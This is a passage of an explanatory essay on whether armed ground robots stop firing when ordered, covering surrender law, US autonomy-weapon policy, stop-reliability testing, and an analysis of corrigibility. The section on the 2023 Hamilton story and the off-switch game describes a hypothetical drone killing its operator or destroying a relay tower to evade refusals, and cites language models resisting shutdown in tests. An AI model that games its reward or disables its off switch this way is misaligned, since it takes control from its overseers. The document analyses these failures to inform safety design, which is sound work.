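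The video also reaches the operator late. Suppose it takes 0.25 seconds to arrive, the operator needs a second to recognise raised hands and release the trigger, and the order takes another 0.25 seconds to stop the gun. At ten rounds a second, continuous fire would send 15 rounds towards a man who has already surrendered. If the operator fires six-round bursts with two-second pauses, at most one burst can fall within those 1.5 seconds, so the man faces no more than six rounds, and between three and four on average. Short bursts therefore spare him more rounds than a faster radio, which at best could save the half second of transmission, or five rounds of continuous fire.

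A robot without a microphone also cannot pick up shouting, which is one of the ordinary ways to surrender. Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) describes soldiers near Huliaipole who heard a machine gun and gave up without realising that a robot was firing it. They could easily have shouted their surrender, believing that a gunner would hear them. Foot patrols were working with robots in that area, so somebody may have been close enough to hear.

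Wounded soldiers have the least chance of making themselves understood. Article 41 protects someone who is unconscious or too badly hurt to fight, even if they give no signal, but only if the attacker recognises this or should have. Before the second robot set out at Kharkiv, the operators knew that a charge of more than 20 kg had exploded at the entrance of an occupied dugout. If everybody inside had been unconscious, nobody could have signalled surrender, and the second explosion would have killed people who could no longer fight.

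A drone above the roof could not have shown the operators who was still able to fight. They had reason to suspect that there were survivors, and a dugout with armed survivors is a lawful target. Since the unit's soldiers were not under fire, the operators could have used a loudspeaker and waited a few minutes with little disadvantage. This would have given any survivors a chance to come out, unless they were unconscious.

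Jasutis and colleagues suggest that, before engaging, a commander may have to use readily available equipment, such as binoculars or night-vision goggles, to check whether an enemy has surrendered. Applied to robots, this would mean that a unit with a drone already overhead should check the drone's video before firing. Better cameras could then make the legal duty stricter, because an operator who can see more "should recognise" more.

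### False surrenders

Some fighters pretend to surrender in order to kill their captors. US marines died in at least two such ambushes in Iraq in 2003. Jasutis and colleagues report that American soldiers then became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not surrender in exactly the right way. The false surrenders therefore also harmed people who really did want to give up.

A robot can reduce the danger of taking prisoners. Fedorishin pointed out that if a prisoner sets off a grenade beside the robot, the worst result is the loss of "some metal". A soldier in the same place would have to decide within a second whether a man reaching inside his jacket was going for a weapon or a bandage, but the robot's operator can wait to see what he takes out.

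A surrendering soldier who attacks the robot commits a hostile act and loses his protection, so the operator may shoot him even if nobody's life is in danger. The decision is harder when surrendering soldiers run. Jasutis and colleagues imagine 40 soldiers approaching to surrender, 20 of whom suddenly start to run towards their captors. They may be attacking or fleeing their own side's fire. An operator with no soldiers nearby can back the robot away and see what they do. If friendly infantry are 50 metres behind the robot, the operator has only a few seconds to decide.

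### Guarding prisoners without hands

Captors should restrain and search prisoners immediately, but a tracked robot armed with a machine gun can do neither. The men near Lyman partly made up for this by removing their own equipment. They could still have hidden a grenade under their clothes, so the soldiers who received them faced some risk.

The robot also gives its operator few options for using force. If a prisoner gets up and walks away, his captors may use only the force necessary to stop him. A guard could chase or grab him. The operator of an armed robot can warn him through a loudspeaker (if the robot has one), fire into the ground, shoot him or let him go.

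Soldiers who surrender to a robot are also in danger from other weapons. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask how a drone operator would tell the rest of the army that the people walking towards its lines have surrendered. A mortar crew or another drone pilot might see only enemy soldiers approaching. Accepting a surrender through a robot can therefore require ordering every unit along the route to cease fire, and some of those units may never have been in contact with the robot's operator.

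Once people are in Ukraine's power, it has to protect, feed and treat them. A robot can carry a prisoner. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) reports that Ukraine's security service used an armed Droid TW 12.7 to move a captured Russian from a forward position to other members of the service. But somebody has to lift an unconscious man onto the robot. If unusual combat conditions make evacuation impossible, Article 41 requires the captors to release their prisoners and take feasible precautions for their safety. The captors may not shoot prisoners on the grounds that nobody can collect them.

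The need for people grows with the number of prisoners. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's Third Army Corps that an operation that included robots dropped behind Russian lines led to the capture of more than 250 soldiers. CNN could not verify the claim. The corps' video shows human guards leading dozens of men through a forest and making them hold a roll call. Some of the prisoners describe eating bark and grass after running out of supplies, so hunger probably had as much to do with their surrender as the robots did.

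### Does a safe operator show more restraint?

Hambling argues that captors at a distance do not have to decide in a split second, as soldiers do when an enemy appears in front of them. The argument is strong because fear clearly affected the Americans in Iraq, and an operator several kilometres away has no reason to fear a hidden grenade. An operator who waits may still lose the robot, or leave friendly troops without cover if they depend on its fire, but at Kharkiv the operators risked little by waiting for the two men to come out.

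Some legal scholars think the law sometimes requires restraint. Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, argues that the states that agreed to Additional Protocol I accepted important limits on deadly force even against enemies who have not surrendered. If he is right, an operator who could capture a defenceless soldier without risk may sometimes have a duty to try. The opposing view, which armies mostly follow, is that a combatant remains a lawful target everywhere until he offers to surrender, so the operator may shoot him even while he is asleep.

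Even under the opposing view, an operator who is out of danger should sometimes have to wait. The test under Article 41 is what the attacker should recognise in the circumstances, which reasonably include how much danger the attacker is in and how much time there is to look. A marine who shoots at an ambiguous gesture from 10 metres away has an excuse that an operator at a console usually lacks.

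The argument against relying on distance is that the operator has less information. Lisa Shay made this point about SWORDS, whose camera showed less than a soldier's eyes would. A soldier at the dugout might have heard groaning, or someone calling out, before ordering a second charge. But that soldier would also have been in much more danger, and perhaps quicker to throw a grenade. At Kharkiv the view from above was good enough for someone to read a handwritten sign. But armies have more reason to publish videos of successful surrenders than one in which the operator missed a raised hand.

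A crew that is safe and can see clearly may still fire on people who are trying to surrender. In an Iraq war incident revealed by leaked US military logs in 2010, the crew of an Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had come out of a truck wanting to surrender. Headquarters passed on a military lawyer's advice that people cannot surrender to an aircraft and "are still valid targets". The crew opened fire and eventually killed both men. Jasutis and colleagues cite another scholar who called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". The crew had recognised the surrender and had time to ask what to do, so correct advice from headquarters would probably have saved the two men, but a better camera would not have.

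## The US rules on autonomy in weapons: the stop order as a requirement

An operator who recognises a surrender can act on it only if the gun stops on command. The main US policy relevant to this is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued as deputy secretary of defense in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, noted that this was the first major update in a decade.

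In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the secretary of war (the secretary of defense's newer title) 90 days from 5 June 2026, or until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security, a website on law and security policy, described the update as pending. The department does not appear to have published one by early November, so the 2023 text still seems to apply.

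### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not. The software may find, track and rank targets, and even time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons, so SWORDS and Ukraine's Droid presumably belong in the same class.

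The definition depends on how the army intends to use a weapon, even if the weapon is capable of more autonomy. According to Just Security, some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. This matters because most autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

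The Department of Defense requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete each engagement within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version of the rule did not mention the area, and its measures were supposed to "ensure" the result. "Sufficient confidence" is more realistic because testing can't guarantee the result, but it requires someone to decide how much confidence is enough.

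This rule works well for a fire order with limits, such as 30 seconds at one window. It is less clear how the rule applies if the operator's intention changes after 26 seconds because the squad has reached the house early. The sensible reading is that the latest order counts, but the directive does not state this.

Consoles must also show the weapon's status and give trained operators clear, though not necessarily quick, procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. The key, covers and lights on the SWORDS console seem to be an attempt to do this. The Wingman controls would be hard to defend under this requirement because disarming the gun could move both the barrel and the camera. For weapons that use AI, the department adds a principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

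An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Shooting the civilian in the farmhouse example clearly qualifies. A soldier who raises his hands halfway through a burst is a harder case, because he was the intended target when the burst began. Extra rounds into an empty window may not be an unintended engagement at all, but they would still be a failure under the directive. The directive uses that term for any loss of intended function, whether from human error, degraded communications, jamming, a coding error or a malfunction, so it applies to every link of the order chain.

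The directive's strongest wording on stopping applies to a different class, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets while a person watches. The operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has no such phrase. The omission may reflect an assumption that a person who chooses each target can always stop shooting at it, but a runaway gun keeps firing after the operator releases the trigger.

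### The missing rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text does not contain this rule.

The definition still covers most of what the old rule covered. A robot intended to choose new targets when its link fails would be an autonomous weapon, and would normally need the senior approvals. The difference arises when a software fault makes a robot pick a new target after losing contact. The robot's design breaks the old rule, but the robot still fits the definition, which depends on intent, because nobody intended this.

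If the link is lost, neither version requires the gun to stop firing at a target the operator has already selected. Both allow the robot to go safe or finish its task, and rule out only the selection of new targets (in 2023 by implication). However, the requirement to keep within the intended time and area limits how the robot may finish its task. A fire order with no time limit would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, because after a lost link the gun would stop only when it ran out of ammunition.

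### No stop time and no failure rate

The directive sets no maximum stop time or acceptable failure rate. This is reasonable because it covers missiles, ships and aircraft as well as guns, and a half-second delay has different consequences for each. Instead, the Department of Defense makes its under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, along with "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. Those parts usually include the radio, the kill switch and the trigger circuit.

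A testable requirement for a machine gun might be that the last round leaves the barrel within half a second of the operator releasing the trigger, in at least 9,999 of 10,000 attempts. The half-second limits the harm in an ordinary stop, and the 9,999 limits how often the gun may keep firing longer than that. A tester needs both numbers to decide whether the gun passes.

The overdue update may not supply them. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but sets no time limit for that action. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on. A stop channel therefore has to work for the chain of command and nobody else, which again means authenticating every order.

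### One hazard under the safety standard

The directive requires programmes to follow MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard method for managing safety risks. Engineers describe a hazard, rate how bad and how likely the resulting accident could be, and combine the two ratings into a risk level. Here the hazard is "gun continues to fire after the cease-fire order".

The standard's worst severity category, catastrophic, includes any accident that could kill someone, and a single extra round can do that. Shorter belts and end-stops make a death less likely but don't change the severity rating.

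The standard rates a hazard's probability from "frequent" to "improbable" over the life of one item. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if it is "occasional", a serious risk if "remote", and a medium risk if "improbable". This gives engineers a method for rating risk, but no risk level automatically bans a weapon. A named person must accept the risk and answer for the result. A high risk needs the signature of the service's top acquisition official, whereas a programme manager can accept a medium one.

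Engineers also rate how much control the software has. In the top category, "autonomous", the software controls dangerous hardware and nothing else can intervene in time. In the next, "semi-autonomous", there is time for an independent safety mechanism to act. Directive 3000.09 uses these words differently. A robot whose operator picks every target is semi-autonomous under the directive, but if one program controls the trigger and is the only way to stop the gun, that program is "autonomous" under the safety standard. Adding an independent kill switch moves the program down to "semi-autonomous", provided there is time to press the switch. There probably wasn't enough time at Lohatlha. Because the hazard is catastrophic, software in either category gets the most thorough checking, which includes analysis of the code.

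The standard also ranks the remedies, with designing out the hazard first, then safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. For a runaway gun, using an externally powered weapon that stops firing when its motor stops comes close to designing out the hazard. A motorised belt cutter is a safety device, and telling soldiers to keep clear of the barrel is a procedure.

The department's safety guide for unmanned systems, first issued in 2007, applies this thinking to robots. An authorised person should be able to abort an operation and return the machine to a safe state if possible, and a machine that loses its command link should go into a state chosen in advance. Firing should require at least two separate messages, each from a separate human action, but the guide has no such rule for aborting.

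### Thirty thousand clean stops

Suppose the gun fails to stop with probability p each time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of n clean stops in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean stops, the tester can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean stops. At 20 rounds per burst, that many tests would use 600,000 rounds. At one burst a minute, they would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour days.

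A gun that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 stops without a failure. A gun with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74 percent chance. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 stops in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim.

The safety standard's probabilities cover the item's whole life, so the result still needs converting. Assume, for illustration, that a robot stops firing 1,000 times in its life and that one in ten failed stops kills somebody. The table uses the standard's suggested probability bands.

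| Failures to stop (just under) | Chance of a death in the robot's life | Probability level | Risk level | Clean stops needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Occasional | High | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Remote | Serious | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | Improbable | Medium | 300 million |

Even 30,000 clean stops, an enormous test for one gun, would leave the hazard in the highest risk level, and no army will test 300 million. Engineers can test the electronics cheaply without ammunition, perhaps millions of times, but this leaves out the part that causes a runaway. The test stops also have to resemble those in combat. A test on a dry range with a perfect radio link provides little evidence about a hot, muddy gun whose signal is being jammed.

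### When two stops share a cause

A second way to stop the gun seems to make the required reliability much easier to demonstrate. If two independent channels each fail 1 time in 100, both fail together 1 time in 100 × 100, or 1 in 10,000. Showing a 1-in-100 failure rate takes only 300 stops without a failure per channel, so 600 tests appear to be enough, compared with the 30,000 needed to show the 1-in-10,000 rate directly.

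The flaw is the word "independent". Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too:

- Shared failures: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Separate failures that happen to coincide: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081
- Total: 0.001081, or about 1 in 925

The pair therefore fails about 1 time in 1,000, roughly ten times the rate given by simple multiplication. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared failures would disable it too. Making the shared causes rarer would help, but the improvement is hard to demonstrate. Six hundred separate tests measure how often each channel fails, but not how often they fail together. Proving directly that joint failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 again takes 30,000 tests.

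Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure in the design. SWORDS avoided several of these by using two links, but one operator held both devices and both channels ended in the same machine gun. An inattentive operator or a runaway gun would defeat both channels.

A better second channel would operate a different mechanism, such as a belt cutter, and a different person would hold its switch. Mud or a powerful jammer might still defeat both channels, so the share of failures common to both would not fall to zero. The unmanned-systems guide includes a precept on minimising common causes of failure, but a designer must think of those causes beforehand to follow it.

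### Field now and correct in use

While robots are tested to gather this much proof, soldiers keep doing the dangerous jobs the robots might have taken over. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They want the US to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. They see dependence on a continuous link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's drones and ground robots.

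Their evidence about Russia is less clear than their conclusion. They write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a platform, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Their proposal is also more cautious than the slogan, because it would begin in US training and exercises, where a failed stop is easier to notice and investigate.

US policy has moved toward speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo on 28 September that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Officials must grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The memo covers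 only weapons against drones, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that Hegseth had reissued it with corrections. Two days after signing the original memo, Hegseth ordered work on a new way of buying autonomous systems of all kinds, which National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes as built around rapid testing and fielding.

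In war, a robot that sometimes fails to stop firing can still save more lives than it takes. As a rough example, suppose a soldier in a forward position has a 1 in 100 chance of dying on each mission. A robot that replaces the soldier is ordered to stop firing 20 times per mission, fails to stop 1 time in 1,000, and kills somebody in one failure out of ten. On average, it causes one unintended death per 500 missions, so over 1,000 missions it would kill two people and save ten. In a peacetime live-fire exercise, where a soldier's risk might be 1 in 100,000, using the same robot would be indefensible because it would kill far more people than it saved.

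This calculation is weak because it counts all lives alike. The two people the robot kills may be civilians, who gain nothing from the ten soldiers' safety, so Lisa Shay's objection to SWORDS applies here too. The case for early fielding is strongest where no civilians or friendly infantry are in front of the gun.

Combat produces evidence quickly. NC13 claims 700 armed deployments. If each involved ten stops and no stop failed, those 7,000 stops would put the failure rate below about 1 in 2,300. But the unit has not published a count of failed stops, and an operator 10 km away may not notice that a gun fired three rounds too many.

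Correcting software while the robots are in use also weakens the evidence from that use. If the manufacturer changes the software every month, a year's 7,000 stops become fewer than 600 for each version, and the tester can claim only that each version fails less than about 1 time in 200. Older results still count if the change could not have affected stopping, but somebody has to establish that. The Department of Defense requires more testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the counter-drone memo bars services from repeating a safety review unless a "material change" creates a new risk. That is reasonable for identical hardware, but testers often find it hard to know which software changes are material until after the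 tests.

The best way to update software quickly and still prove that the stop function works is probably to keep that function separate from everything that changes. A circuit with its own receiver and its own way of stopping the gun can stay the same for years, building up a record of successful stops, while engineers update the driving and aiming software every week.

Under the directive, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the requirements on ending engagements and deactivating functions. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 clause drops that exception, although another part of the directive still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. ETO Agora, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a legislative provision that would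 require the secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

Speed may also change what the stop order is for. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that forecasts systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If this forecast comes true, a person will no longer give the fire order, and the stop order will be the main control left. A failure rate that seems tolerable when the stop order is a backup would then be much harder to accept.

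### The talks in Geneva

International rules might set a stricter standard. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that in September 2026 the states agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A review conference from 16 to 20 November was due to consider the next steps. The article mentions no agreed duty to let a person intervene in an attack or deactivate the weapon.

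The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons any later rule would cover. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose definition the article cites, treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. How well a weapon stops doesn't affect whether it meets this definition. SWORDS, the Wingman robot and the Droid would all fall outside it however badly they stopped, and a weapon that chose its own targets would count as autonomous even with a perfect stop switch.

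The test becomes difficult in attacks like the one on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators who examined the wreckage believe that people directed the drone to the station and that its software then picked out a specific target there, apparently the propane tanks. Calling off such an attack would require a working link during the last seconds of flight, when a small drone near the ground is most likely to have lost it.

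In 2023 the same talks had already produced a report recommending limits on an autonomous weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. A time limit is weaker than a cease-fire order because nobody can use it to stop an attack early when a civilian appears. But it needs no radio link, so it can end an attack even when the weapon cannot receive an order.

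## The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator: software that weighs the order to stop

A time limit or stop order works only if something in the weapon, often software, acts on it. In May 2023, a US Air Force colonel told a conference about a drone whose training had led it to attack its operator. This had never happened, even in a simulation. But the story describes one way a cease-fire order could fail even when the radio and gun work perfectly.

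### What Hamilton said

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit held in London on 23 and 24 May. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) summarised his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?"

In Hamilton's account, a simulated drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It earned points for destroying them, but a human operator had the final say on each one and sometimes refused. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator. The drone responded by destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

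The story spread quickly, and on 2 June the Society published a correction. According to *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way. He still considered the outcome plausible. In Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

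"We were training it in simulation" is an odd slip for a test officer to make. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the events had taken place, but could not establish who had devised the thought experiment. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* pointed out that the headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base, where Hamilton worked. Hamilton would have known about such a test, and he also denied that it had happened.

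### When silence counts as permission

Nobody trained the drone, so the story is not evidence of how a real one would behave. It can only show which behavior a certain scoring system would reward, and even that depends on details Hamilton left out.

Killing the operator helps the drone only if it can fire without permission. If it needs a "yes" for each target, it can earn no more points once the operator is dead. The drone in the story must therefore have been free to fire unless it was told "no". Designers face the same choice when they decide whether a robot that loses its link should go safe or carry on selecting targets. The War Zone asked whether a drone that was supposed to need human approval had somehow been able to rewrite its own limits. It also asked what fail-safes were in place, and suggested that a remote kill switch or a way to shut off the weapons directly might have prevented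 the attack.

Training is another difficulty with the story. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that score well. It could have learned to attack the operator only if the simulation's designers had included an operator it could hit and had let the scoring continue after the hit.

DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) quoted several specialists on the story. Paul Scharre said such programs often do surprising things, usually because they follow instructions literally or find loopholes in the scoring, and rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, didn't think the events could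 have happened as Hamilton described, and said the review under Directive 3000.09 would have caught the problem.

Michael Horowitz, who helped revise that directive, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment should increase confidence in the Pentagon, because it showed that people were thinking about safety before even running a simulation. That is a generous reading, since imagining a failure is a good start but doesn't show that anyone has prevented it.

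### Points for obeying

Suppose there are ten missile sites worth ten points each, and the operator would refuse permission to strike three of them. If the drone attacks the operator or the tower, it does so before the operator rules on any site and can then destroy all ten.

| Scoring rule | Drone obeys | Drone kills the operator | Drone destroys the tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten points per site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 |
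| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| Ten points per site the operator approved | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty in the second row removes one way of avoiding the order but not the other. The designers could add a penalty for destroying the tower, but they would also need penalties for the relay aircraft, the antenna and everything else that links the operator to the drone. The third rule works better because the drone gains nothing from losing contact. But a drone that earns points only for approved targets scores higher when more targets look like missile sites on the operator's screen, so training could favour sending misleading pictures.

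Some researchers have tried to change how the program learns instead of how it scores. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Orseau and Armstrong, who showed that people can repeatedly interrupt certain learning programs without distorting what the programs learn. The guarantee applies only to those programs and only as training continues indefinitely, so it provides little assurance about a program that an army has already put into a weapon.

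### Two kinds of stop switch

SWORDS had a kill switch that cut the power directly and a stop switch on the console that relied on the robot's main controller to carry out the command. With ordinary software, the stop switch can fail if the program crashes or contains a mistake. If the controller runs a program trained to maximise a score, the switch can also fail because stopping lowers the score.

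Once somebody presses a power switch, its effect does not depend on the software's aims, but those aims could affect whether anybody presses it. If the same program chooses what the operator sees, it may leave out a civilian in the line of fire. A robot that drives itself could also move out of radio range, although SWORDS lost power anyway when it lost the kill switch's signal.

### The off-switch game

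Could a machine have a reason of its own to leave its off switch alone? Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this with a simple model. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. U may be positive or negative, and the robot doesn't know which, but its only goal is to do what is best for that person. It has three options:

- act without asking, which yields U;
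- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off.

If the robot decides alone, it must rely on the average value of U, written E[U]. It acts if E[U] is above zero and otherwise switches itself off, so its expected result is max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and zero. If it defers to a person who knows the true value of U and judges correctly, the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is then max(U, 0) in each case, and the expected result is the average of these, E[max(U, 0)].

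Deferring is never worse. For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

For a gun that is already firing, U is the value of continuing to fire. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that continuing protects the squad, which is worth +1, and a 0.3 probability that a civilian has walked into the line of fire, which makes continuing worth −2.

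- Acting alone: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1
- Deferring: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The robot does better by 0.6 if it leaves the switch working, entirely because in 30 percent of cases the person stops it and avoids a loss of 2. Unlike Hamilton's drone, which treated a refusal only as an obstacle, a robot built this way would treat a cease-fire order as useful information about what the person wants.

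### When the machine is certain or the person errs

If the robot's software assigns continuing a value of +1 with no uncertainty, the expected value is 1 whether the robot acts alone or defers to a person who never makes a mistake. If the person wrongly stops it one time in 20, the expected value of deferring falls to 0.95. The person's decision adds no information to the software's estimate, so even a small chance of a mistaken stop is a reason to disable the switch.

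When the robot is uncertain, the person can make many more mistakes before it stops being worthwhile for the robot to defer. The table uses the same values, +1 and −2, and assumes the person is equally likely to err in either direction.

| Chance that continuing is good | Acting alone | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting alone is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 46% |
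| 90% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Hamilton's drone belongs in the bottom row. Its only goal was its score, so there was no uncertainty about what was valuable. By that score, every refusal by the operator was an error because it turned ten points into none.

Sometimes the machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use.

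The model of human error is too optimistic for a battlefield because it assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. The operator in the farmhouse example, whose camera is zoomed in on a window, can miss a civilian when the stakes are highest. The result also assumes that nothing is lost by asking. In the first row of the table, waiting for an answer is worthwhile as long as the loss from waiting is less than 0.6. In the third row, the limit is 0.02, and the loss from a few seconds without covering fire could easily exceed that.

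The person may also know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant program that has code for deleting a user's files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version is running. Newer code would crash the old system, so a user with the old system refuses whenever the assistant asks. If the assistant always asks, the average payoff is 1. Even though the user makes no error of reasoning, the average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about newer code and runs older code without asking, because older code does little harm on the new system.

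The obvious remedy is to tell the user more, and Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision. Telling the user more, but not everything, is less dependable, and in some of their examples it makes the assistant defer less. An armed robot could seldom send its operator everything its sensors record, and jamming, which already pushes designers towards autonomy, would further reduce what it could send.

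A more basic limit is that the robot in the game can learn what the person wants only from the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act. The proof also covers only a robot whose goal is to benefit the person. Nobody can reliably train that goal into a weapon, so the game is better read as a description of the conditions that would have to hold than as a design.

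### Present robots and language models

The reported causes of failures in armed ground robots so far include wiring faults and a burnt-out motor on SWORDS, and lost radio contact on the Uran-9. No published account describes a ground robot whose software worked against a stop order to improve a score. Some Ukrainian robots have software that tracks targets, but the operator still decides when to fire.

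The question becomes more practical if armies connect weapons to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some of these models sometimes resisted being shut down, although clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the resistance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this evidence far too limited to show that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The evidence is even weaker when applied to guns, but it is a good reason not to make a language model the only part of a weapon that can carry out a cease-fire order.

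### What developers and the Pentagon said

In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed because the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive refused on 26 February, saying the proposed contract did almost nothing to prevent Claude from being used in fully autonomous weapons or for the mass surveillance of Americans.

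Anthropic objected that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to select and engage targets without a person. It did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. In its statement, it called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be too. It had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic's objection would apply even to a model with the right goal if it too often mistook civilians for soldiers, whereas the software in Hamilton's story pursues the wrong goal very effectively.

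The Pentagon held that suppliers must permit use for "all lawful purposes" and that private companies have no right to restrict military operations, according to Vesti.bg's *Президентът на Anthropic атакува OpenAI заради сделка с Пентагона*. This position has some merit because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

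OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then reached its own agreement. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI’s statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* lists three "red lines", including one against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* is narrower, prohibiting this only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so the clause might not cover a weapon the Pentagon had approved.

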